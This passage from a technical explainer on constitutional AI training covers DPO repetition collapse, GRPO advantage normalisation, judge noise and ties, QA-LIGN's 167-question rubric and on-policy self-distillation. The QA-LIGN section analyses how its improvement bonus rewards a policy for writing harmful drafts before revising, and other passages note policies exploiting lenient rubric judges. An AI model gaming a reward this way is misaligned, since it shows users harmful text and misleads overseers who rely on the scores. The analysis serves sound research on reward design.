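MT-Bench rates helpfulness in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the drop in score came in the second turn. The training data likely contributed, because Zhang's two constitutional stages used only harmful prompts, while Bai and colleagues had mixed in ordinary requests. Zhang did not report scores for the model between the stages, so we can't tell from the table how much of either change came from DPO.

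Some of the trained model's answers also ended by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day, with a smiley. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many of the model's own revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Fine-tuning on these revisions taught the model to repeat itself, and the repetition spread from emojis to whole sentences.

DPO was unlikely to correct this. The reference model was the fine-tuned model, which already had the habit, so keeping it didn't move the policy away from the reference. GPT-4o was judging harmfulness, and a string of friendly farewells isn't harmful. If both answers in a pair trailed off in the same way, their endings provided little training signal.

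Zhang suggests that self-improvement may be an emergent ability that small models lack, but the experiment covered only one model size, so it doesn't test this. The 2022 experiment differed in its data as well as its model size. It used far more examples, and a large share of them were ordinary conversation, so a fault in the revisions could more easily dominate Zhang's dataset.

#### Cleaning the data

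Zhang had proposed using a stronger model to clean the revisions, and did so in a 2026 follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off endings from the revisions before fine-tuning, and later from both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o judged them. It was instructed not to add content or change how far an answer complied with the request, since either could have changed which answer should be preferred.

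Training on the 9,844 cleaned pairs was stable. The average margin rose from 0.02 to 0.377, and the share of pairs in which the policy favoured the winner rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. The low starting share means little, because every margin is zero at the first step. With β = 0.1, the final log-ratios averaged about +4.7 for winners and +0.9 for losers, so training had made both more likely.

Zhang reads these curves as a sign that the collapse is gone, but had not yet run the held-out evaluation, so there are no new figures for attack success, MT-Bench or repetition. The curves are weak evidence because they measure how well the policy separates given pairs, not the quality of the text it generates. Zhang notes that they match the healthy part of the curves from the 2025 run, which produced the model that repeated itself. Because both answers were cleaned, there is also no pair in which a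 repetitive answer loses to a clean one, so DPO had no direct training signal against repetition.

GPT-4o supplied the preferences in both studies, and the second also used GPT-4o-mini as an editor. Llama 3-8B criticised and revised its own answers, but neither study tested whether it could also judge them.

### Two constitutions through the same pipeline

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether the choice of constitution still matters after DPO. It uses two generated constitutions of ten principles each. A model inferred one from people's choices between answers. The other drew on the reasons people wrote for their choices and on their general statements of what they wanted from AI.

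The constitution inferred from choices alone is almost entirely about style, with principles such as giving a detailed, well-explained answer. The other constitution includes principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. The researchers point out that principles a model already follows rarely show up in people's choices, because both answers usually satisfy them.

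A Mistral 7B model was trained on each constitution, first on revisions and then with DPO. For each constitution, GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers to 4,000 red-team prompts under randomly drawn principles. Without the pairs it failed to decide, 3,976 remained for the constitution based on reasons and values, and 3,974 for the one based on choices.

| Result | Reasons and values | Choices alone |
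|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| BBQ, accuracy on a test of social bias | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Red-team answers with harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Red-team answers that reduce harm or redirect the user | 75% | 37% |

The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, but their answers to 100 red-team prompts differed greatly. The researchers themselves assigned the themes in those answers. Both training stages used the constitution, so the difference can't be attributed to DPO alone.

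The order of the answers may also have biased the pairs. The policy wrote answer A with less randomness than answer B, and the description of the procedure does not mention swapping their order. If the judge tended to favour whichever answer came first, it would have favoured the less random answers. This would affect both constitutions alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

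### A judge stronger than the teacher

In the Llama and Mistral experiments, the judge was a stronger model than the policy. In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues had questioned what such results prove. Many open models at the time combined supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 answers with DPO on GPT-4 preferences. The DPO stage appeared to help a great deal, but it was also the first stage that GPT-4 influenced.

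Sharma and colleagues compared the two stages on the same prompts. They fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. Then they skipped DPO and fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, which did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the preferences, adding DPO brought little or no benefit. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

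The same model, with the same prompt, judged both the training pairs and the final evaluation, which favoured DPO. The result therefore suggests that much of the reported gain from AI feedback came from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one.

The proposed explanation uses a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Training the student on perfectly labeled pairs of its own answers improves it, but those pairs contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher still works better. One attempt to escape this limit is to repeat DPO, with the improved policy writing and judging new pairs each round.

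These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024 and measured general instruction-following, not adherence to a constitution. They also depend on having a better model to imitate. A policy that judges itself has no such model, so the nearest equivalent is fine-tuning on its own revisions. In the Reflect experiment, this fine-tuning worked far better than DPO on pairs of drafts and revisions, but the training settings differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

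## Feeding principle-based scores to GRPO

GRPO uses a judge's numerical scores directly, without preference pairs or PPO's value model. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 for training on mathematics, where a program can check each answer. GRPO magnifies small differences between scores and gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. Both properties cause more trouble when the scores come from a judge applying principles than when they come from a program checking answers.

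### The group average replaces the value model

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* answers and the judge scores all of them. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, μ is the group's average score, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average.

Suppose the judge grades five answers F, C, B, B and A, which convert to scores of −1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.67.

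| Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.22 | −1.81 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.16 |

Training makes the A and B answers more probable and the other two less probable. The C answer has a positive score but a negative advantage, because the policy usually scores higher on this prompt.

PPO would get that expectation from its value model. GRPO estimates it from the other answers in the group, and Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) that this is the only part of PPO it replaces. The probability ratio and the clipping stay the same. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the smaller of PPO's clipped and unclipped terms for token *t* of answer *i*, with $A_i$ as the advantage, and let $n_i$ be the number of tokens in that answer. Training then maximises the average over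 prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} c_{i,t} \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL penalty is a separate term, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward.

GRPO saves memory by dropping the value model. With 7-billion-parameter models, the weights take 42 gigabytes instead of PPO's 56. But GRPO also assigns credit less precisely. PPO can give most of the credit for a good answer to the sentence that advised against hacking the wifi, while GRPO gives every token the same advantage, including any stock phrase at the end.

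GRPO also discards the overall size of the differences between scores. Doubling every score in a group doubles both each score's distance from the group mean and the standard deviation it is divided by, so the advantages don't change. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap, so they carry the same information as a hard label. GRPO therefore loses much of the benefit of the soft labels that Bai and colleagues used to preserve the strength of the judge's preference.

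### Dividing by the spread magnifies judge noise

Now suppose five answers score 0.80, 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. The standard deviation is only 0.0063, so the second answer gets an advantage of 1.58 and the last gets −1.58. A lead of 0.01 over the average produces a larger advantage here than a lead of 0.78 did in the first group. If the judge's scores vary by a few hundredths for reasons unrelated to quality, the policy learns mostly from noise.

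*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has one of 0.05, about 96% of the variance is noise. Yet after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this group influences the policy about as much as one with large, real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the resulting error in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. For a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the scores quadruples that limit.

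Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often an answer's advantage has the right sign. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average, and with independent, normally distributed noise, the probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the noise. With five answers, the sign is right 99% of the time if the standard deviation of true quality is twice that of the noise, 87% if the two are equal, 71% if it is half as large, and 54%, close to chance, if it is a tenth as large.

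#### How noisy judges are

The answers in a GRPO group differ in wording and layout, so it matters whether those differences affect the judge's scores. Scoring the same answer repeatedly doesn't test this, though it can make a judge look very reliable. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge scored ten fixed solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on the rubric agreed at a rate of 0.983.

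Zheng and colleagues tested this with travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan 55 times, changing the order, formatting or phrasing but not the substance. Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same score when it rescored an identical plan, so a developer who measured noise only by repeating the judgement would have found none. But across rewritten versions of medium-quality plans for eight people, its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

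A rubric with fixed criteria and weights reduced the variance for eight-person plans from 1.57 to 0.82. For two-person plans it increased the variance from 0.45 to 0.70, so the rubric helped only when the judge had many interests to balance. A judge applying a constitution also has to balance several considerations, but the experiment didn't test a constitution.

#### Whether to keep the division

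The simplest fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The top answer then has an advantage of 0.78 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores from a preference model. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

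*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains why the type of reward matters in GRPO. In a group of eight answers scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless the scores are all the same. Dividing by it therefore changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 from one group to another. Fractional scores have no such limit. In the paper's recommendation task, a suggestion's reward was the share of people who had named that item. An item that one person in 40 had named could get the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. One training run with these rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but that is a worst case, since another run with a control on length trained normally.

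The division may still be worth keeping, because prompts differ in how much their scores vary, and without rescaling, the ones with large spreads dominate each update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that per-prompt scaling can speed up learning under certain conditions, with the largest benefit expected when the prompts are very different. The proof assumes exact gradients, though, so it doesn't cover a noisy judge.

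A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the two example groups made up a batch, that standard deviation would be about 0.48. The lead of 0.78 would become an advantage of 1.64, and the lead of 0.01 would become an advantage of 0.02. This seems the better default for scores from a constitutional judge, which are often fractional and close together.

### When every answer gets the same score

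If all the scores in a group are equal, each score's difference from the average is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula gives 0/0, which implementations treat as an advantage of zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible, even though generating and judging them used compute. The KL penalty can still move the policy towards the reference model.

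Ties are common with pass-or-fail scores. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, 59% of groups of five will have identical scores. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found identical scores in 28% to 45% of groups while models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were being trained on mathematics. Across 245 training runs, the share of such groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, difficulty and group size, any of which could have affected both the share of tied groups and the final accuracy.

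#### Judges that run out of criticism

With a rubric, ties come mostly from answers that the judge can't fault, whereas in mathematics many come from problems that the policy can't yet solve. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rubric scores from a smaller, fixed judge, Qwen3-1.7B. All eight answers had the same score in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those ties and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, even though the method keeps revising the rubric during training.

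The groups without ties had a related problem. In about three-quarters of all groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, and the average standard deviation fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training. At that level, GRPO multiplies score differences by about 15, compared with 1.5 in the first worked group. As the policy improves, more of its training signal therefore depends on distinctions that the judge may not make reliably.

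Lenient judging can cause the same problem. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), judges sometimes credit an answer for content it doesn't contain. An answer that leaves out a required warning can then score as high as one that includes it, or higher, and training reinforces the vaguer answer.

#### Proposed remedies

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and samples others in their place, a method called dynamic sampling (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). Chen and colleagues also discard groups that are nearly tied, initially those with a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, a threshold that would exclude the second worked group. When they trained on every group instead, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Discarding groups avoids harmful updates, but the policy can't learn anything about the prompts that are removed.

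Larger groups make ties less likely. At a 90% pass rate, moving from four answers to eight reduces the share of tied groups from 66% to 43%. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), this change raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.4% to 81.7%. With four answers, accuracy reached 73.8% when each score was compared with a fixed reference instead of the group's average. Under that comparison, a group in which every answer fails still pushes the policy away from those answers.

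He et al. add made-up scores to a tied group before calculating the advantages. Suppose five correct answers all score 1 and 60% of groups in the batch are tied. The method adds scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which lowers the average to 0.78 and gives each real answer an advantage of about +0.77. This improved math accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

Fixed references and made-up scores work when a tie at the top score means the answers are correct. With a saturated judge, they would reinforce every answer in which the judge found no fault, including bad ones.

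More detailed scores are a more promising remedy for principle-based training. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains models to search for information, added rubric scores to a reward based on the final answer. Between 32% and 42% of the previously tied groups then had some spread, and groups where every answer was wrong improved most. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends keeping partial credit for the same reason. But detailed scoring turns many exact ties into near-ties, and GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the group's spread. Developers who add rubric criteria should therefore check that the new differences reflect quality, or stop dividing by each group's spread.

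### QA-LIGN: a constitution as 167 questions

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model on a constitution with three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini expanded these into 40 narrower topics and 167 questions, which the researchers lightly edited. Forty-two of the questions are true-or-false gates that detect serious violations, and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. For example, the gate on physical harm asks whether the answer avoids giving specific steps or tools for causing harm. A graded question then asks how effectively the answer guides the person to safer options.

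Four steps turn the judge's verdicts into a score.

1. Grades become numbers: A is 1, B is 0.5, C is 0.1, D is −0.5 and F is −1.
2. A topic scores −1 if the answer fails any of its gates. Otherwise, it gets the lowest of its grades.
3. Each principle's score is the average of its topic scores.
4. The answer's score is whichever is lower, the harmlessness score or the average of all three principles:

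$$R = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.4 for harmlessness, the average is 0.47 but the final score is −0.4. The rule doesn't favour empty refusals, since a perfectly harmless answer with −0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty scores only 0.3.

Dineen and colleagues write that a single safety violation caps the reward, but the cap can be loose because harmlessness is an average over as many as 14 topics. An answer that fails one gate and gets an A on the other 13 topics still scores 0.86 for harmlessness. The cap becomes severe only when an answer fails on several topics, or when the judge marks most of the other topics as not applicable.

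#### Training to draft, reflect and revise

The policy was an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers used a frozen copy as the judge because models with safety training often refuse to assess harmful text. To check the judge, they used it to score pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset, and the preferred answer scored strictly higher in 94.6% of pairs.

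Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples first taught the policy to write a draft, a short reflection on its faults, and a revision. In these examples, the uncensored model wrote the drafts, the judge's verdicts supplied the content of the reflections, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model wrote the safe revisions. The policy learned the format but still complied with 81% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, compared with 91% before fine-tuning.

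GRPO then ran for 100 updates. Each used 16 new harmful prompts with five answers per prompt, and the judge scored both the draft and the revision in every answer. The judge was no stronger than the policy, so this experiment is closer to pure self-improvement than most of the DPO experiments, though stronger models wrote the questions and a safer model wrote the 500 revisions.

### QA-LIGN against DPO

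For comparison, Dineen and colleagues trained the same uncensored model with DPO for 100 and 800 steps. They measured how often the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each model's answers unsafe and how often each model refused harmless requests.

| Measure (lower is better) | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six general safety tests | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
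| Attack success, HarmBench | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

QA-LIGN did much better than DPO trained for the same number of steps, and about as well as the longer DPO run on the general tests. The longer run was ahead overall on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, but the results varied with the type of attack. Against AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts automatically, QA-LIGN's attack success rate was 52.6%, compared with 80.3% for the longer DPO run. On prompts that another language model had written without examples, the rate was 34.0% for QA-LIGN and 9.9% for the longer DPO run.

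One dataset, ALERT, supplies 91% of the prompts in the general tests, so it largely determines that average. The refusal test had only 200 prompts, each run three times, so 0.7% is about four refusals in 600 answers. The uncensored starting model refused about 5%, so QA-LIGN reduced needless refusals, while DPO left them about the same or slightly increased them. Mathematics and science scores didn't fall, and on GSM8K, QA-LIGN scored 4.1 percentage points above the starting model.

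These results don't show that GRPO is better than DPO, because the training signals came from different sources. In each DPO pair, the winner was an answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the loser was an answer from the uncensored model, with no judge or constitution. With such pairs, the policy can take the shortcut that Wang, Chen and colleagues found and learn the other model's style instead of its reasons for refusing. QA-LIGN also had the 500 priming examples and could revise each answer before the test scored it.

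The same number of steps can also involve different amounts of training. In 100 updates, QA-LIGN's policy generated and trained on 8,000 answers, while the shorter DPO run used 1,600 pairs. The longer DPO run took eight times as many steps as the shorter one, but with batches of 4 pairs instead of 16, so it processed only twice as many pairs.

A fairer test would turn QA-LIGN's scores into preference pairs and train the same starting model on them with DPO. QA-LIGN did feed the scores to a variant of DPO, but it started from models with safety training and measured mostly general abilities, so the result can't be compared with the GRPO run.

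### A bonus that pays for bad drafts

Dineen and colleagues wanted the policy to make real corrections, so they added a bonus for improvement. The reward for a whole answer starts as the draft's score, $R_1$, plus the revision's score, $R_2$. If the revision scores higher, the reward grows by α times the improvement. If it scores lower, the reward shrinks by β times the decline. Collecting the terms gives

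$$r = (1 + k)\,R_2 + (1 - k)\,R_1$$

where *k* is α if the revision scores higher and β otherwise. The researchers set α to 10 and β to 1. This β is a separate setting from the one on the KL penalty.

The formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. With α = 10, the reward for an improved revision simplifies to

$$r = 11R_2 - 9R_1$$

For a given revision, a worse draft therefore raises the reward, as long as the revision scores higher than the draft. Otherwise, the reward simplifies to $2R_2$ and the draft's score has no effect.

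| Draft score | Revision score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 17.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 9.0 |

An answer that goes from terrible to mediocre earns about three times as much reward as one that goes from very good to perfect. Suppose five answers have revisions that all score 0.8, and their drafts score −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. GRPO gives the answer with the worst draft an advantage of +1.98 and the other four negative advantages. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training directly makes the text of the harmful draft more probable.

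Harmful drafts persisted after the 100 updates. Dineen and colleagues expect longer training to improve the drafts, and through them the revisions, because the reward includes a score for both. The formula suggests the opposite, but the persistence alone doesn't prove it, because the policy started out writing harmful drafts and 100 updates may have been too few to change that. Better drafts could also lead to better revisions, and if both scores rise by the same amount, the reward rises by twice that amount. Tracking the draft scores over a longer run would show whether they improve.

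The published attack success rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the researchers removed the draft and the reflection before testing. A user shown the whole output would still see the harmful draft.

Setting both α and β below 1 removes the incentive to write a bad draft first. The draft's score has a weight of 1 − α when the revision is better and 1 − β when it isn't, so a better draft then raises the reward in both cases. With both settings at 0.5, the reward is $1.5R_2 + 0.5R_1$ in either case, and the policy would still gain more from a good revision than from a good draft.

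Dineen and colleagues argue that their reward is hard to exploit because a policy would have to game 167 checks at once. But the bonus gives the policy an incentive to write bad drafts even if the judge answers every question correctly. Gaebler and colleagues note that policies can exploit hand-weighted rubric rewards like this one.

### What the judging costs

A preference model scores an answer in one pass, but QA-LIGN's judge answers each question separately. Dineen and colleagues give the number of judge calls per update as

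$$N_{\text{calls}} = P \times G \times B$$

where *P* is the number of questions, *G* is the number of answers per prompt and *B* is the number of prompts. With 167 questions, five answers and 16 prompts, that is 13,360 calls. Their procedure scores both the draft and the revision, which doubles the total to 26,720 per update, or about 2.7 million over the 100 updates. Training took 8 to 12 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, and judging took up most of that time. The pipeline sends all the questions to the judge together and applies the gates afterwards, so failing a gate doesn't save any calls.

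| Way of scoring 16 prompts with five answers each | Calls per update |
|---|---|
| Preference model | 80 |
| One judge call per answer, with the whole rubric in the prompt | 80 |
| One judge call per question | 13,360 |
| One judge call per question, for drafts and revisions | 26,720 |

Chen and colleagues call the judge once per answer. It reads the whole rubric and returns a single score, so an update with 64 prompts and eight answers each takes 512 calls. Asking 167 questions in separate calls would take 85,504 calls for the same update.

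The cheaper method lets the judge weight the criteria, and the weights may change from one answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues compared equal weights with weights the judge chose each time, using the same ratings of how well each of the eight-person travel plans suited each traveller. The judge's weights raised the variance across rewritten plans from 0.72 to 0.96. A developer can avoid this by asking about each criterion separately but dropping those that rarely distinguish one answer from another, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

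## Training on the words of a critique as well as its score

QA-LIGN's judge answers 167 questions about a response, but GRPO receives a single number. That number doesn't show which questions the response failed or which sentence was at fault, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. If a response to the wifi request explains the law correctly and then recommends an app, a low score makes both parts less likely.

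Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much the missing information helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training problems. The researchers then showed the model its failed answers with one of three kinds of feedback and asked it to try again.

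| Feedback on the failed answer | Wrong answers corrected | Failed problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Some of the last row's advantage comes from the help of a stronger outside model, GPT-4o. In the published example, its critique finds the error and also outlines the correct method.

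### Adding refinements to the group

The same paper introduces Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques during training.

1. The policy writes seven answers to a problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 or 0.
2. If all seven are wrong, a critic explains the errors and the policy rewrites its answers with the critiques in its prompt.
3. The pipeline adds one rewrite to the group, choosing a correct one if it can.
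4. Training uses all eight answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

Seven failures alone would all get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Adding one correct rewrite raises the average reward to 0.125, so the rewrite gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

As with fine-tuning on revisions, training raises the probability of the rewrite given the problem alone. The model uses the critique to produce the rewrite but is not trained to generate the critique.

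A rewrite often contains tokens that the policy would rarely choose without the critique. For rewrites, Critique-GRPO replaces PPO's probability ratio with *p*/(*p* + 0.1), where *p* is the policy's current probability for the token. The update is strongest at *p* = 0.1 and only about a third as strong at *p* = 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens that are unfamiliar but plausible. The method also drops the KL penalty.

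#### Self-critique and outside critics

When Qwen3-8B criticised its own answers, its average pass@1 (the share of problems solved on a single try) across eight benchmarks was 68.1%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. The paper gives the gain as 4.5 points, although these scores differ by 4.3. The model saw the correct answers while writing its critiques. Without the answers, it reached 66.1%, a gain of 2.3 points, which is the fairer guide to what a model can do with its own judgement.

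Outside critics produced larger gains, of 5.6 to 6.8 points, but on a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-8B, training on GPT-4o's critiques resulted in 68.3%, almost the same as self-critique with the correct answers.

The researchers also added their changes to GRPO one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o's critiques.

| Version | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| KL penalty removed | 42.7% |
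| One random refinement added | 43.3% |
| Correct refinements preferred | 44.0% |
| Unfamiliar tokens emphasised | 47.1% |

Refinement by itself added only 0.6 points, while the reshaped update added 3.1. The two gains aren't independent, though, because the reshaping applies only to refinements. Running the full method with a critique that just reports whether the answer is correct measures the effect of the critique's content more cleanly. That version reached 44.6%, so the step-by-step explanation added about 2.5 points. On Qwen3-8B it added 2.2.

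All of these benchmarks are reasoning tasks with checkable answers. None tests whether a model follows principles, and a constitutional version would need a judge to score the rewrites.

### Copying answers from a prompted model

A second approach is distillation from a prompted copy of the model. A model usually behaves better when its prompt includes the relevant principles or a critique, and training can teach it to behave that way without them.

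The simplest version stores the prompted model's answers and fine-tunes on them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes doing this for the company's o-series reasoning models. A reasoning model received safety prompts with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety specification, and produced its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the specification filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the specification from the prompts and fine-tuned on what remained, including the reasoning. Afterwards, it used the same judge to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

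Because the reasoning it trains on cites the specification, the model learns the rules as well as the answers that follow from them. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where only the labels reach the trained model. That fairly describes the 2022 method, but Anthropic now also trains Claude on material about its constitution. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

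*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) objects that this kind of fine-tuning gives equal importance to the recited rules and the analysis of the case.

### Matching probabilities on the policy's own answers

A newer version, on-policy self-distillation, doesn't need the prompted copy to write anything. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call theirs SDPO. The policy answers the prompt *x* as usual, and feedback *f* on that answer arrives. The same model then reads the answer again with *f* in its prompt and computes what it would now expect at each token. Training minimises

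$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token *t*. This loss updates only the policy. If it could also update the copy, the copy might learn to ignore the feedback and agree with the policy.

For a token $y_t$, the resulting advantage is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

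Suppose the policy answers the wifi request by recommending an app, and its answer begins "You could use". The policy gave "use" a probability of 60%, but the copy, with the critique in its prompt, gives it 6%, so the advantage is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. The copy also raises the probability of "ask", which could begin a suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password, from 2% to 40%, for an advantage of 3.0. The policy can learn from "ask" even though it never wrote the word, because the loss compares the whole distribution at each position. The words "You could" are equally likely with or without the critique, so their advantage is near zero.

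Fine-tuning on stored answers instead trains the policy on one chosen token at each position, in texts that the policy might never have generated. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Problems solved | Average on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
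| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the prompted copy's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

Part of SDPO's gain comes from the feedback's content and part from assigning credit token by token. Averaging the token advantages into one number per answer made SDPO perform worse, but it still beat GRPO. Processing an existing answer takes much less compute than generating a new one.

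The copy needs some stability. Using the current policy as the copy, without smoothing, reached only 36.1% before training diverged. A copy frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and two ways of updating it cautiously reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

### When text helps more than a score

A critique's text is most useful when every answer fails, because the tied scores give GRPO no direction while the text still can. But the policy must be able to use the critique. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin with bigger models and a slight one with smaller models, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the small Qwen3-0.6B, combining 90% of GRPO's advantage with 10% of SDPO's worked better than SDPO alone.

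SDPO's performance also depends on the kind of text it trains on. After 60 steps, it reached 39.9% with error messages alone and 48.3% with error messages plus a correct solution that the policy had found itself. A constitutional critique is more like an error message than a worked solution, so it may give a weaker signal than SDPO's headline result suggests.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied where in a response the training signal falls. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique in the copy's prompt. Average accuracy was 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, each method's result is from its best checkpoint on those problems, and the critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, saw the reference solution.

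The token advantages are more informative. When the copy's prompt contained a reference solution, its predictions differed from the policy's almost everywhere, even in fully correct answers, because the reference used different wording and notation. When the prompt contained a good critique instead, the negative advantages clustered around the error.

This pattern appeared only when the critic repeated the correct steps word for word up to the first error and then continued with a corrected version. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the copy still lowered the probability of the correct step. By contrast, putting the policy's whole attempt in the copy's prompt made the copy repeat the attempt's mistakes more often in Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, and reduced the trained policy's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. An ordinary constitutional critique, such as "this response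 is preachy", repeats none of the response, so it might lead the copy to lower the probability of good passages as well as bad ones. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes directly on correct answers and uses self-distillation only for incorrect ones.

A developer can partly check in advance whether this training will help. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) relates a programming model's final performance to the initial gap between its performance with and without the extra text. If a critique in the prompt barely improves the answers, distilling its effect is unlikely to help much.

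### Putting a constitution in the copy's prompt

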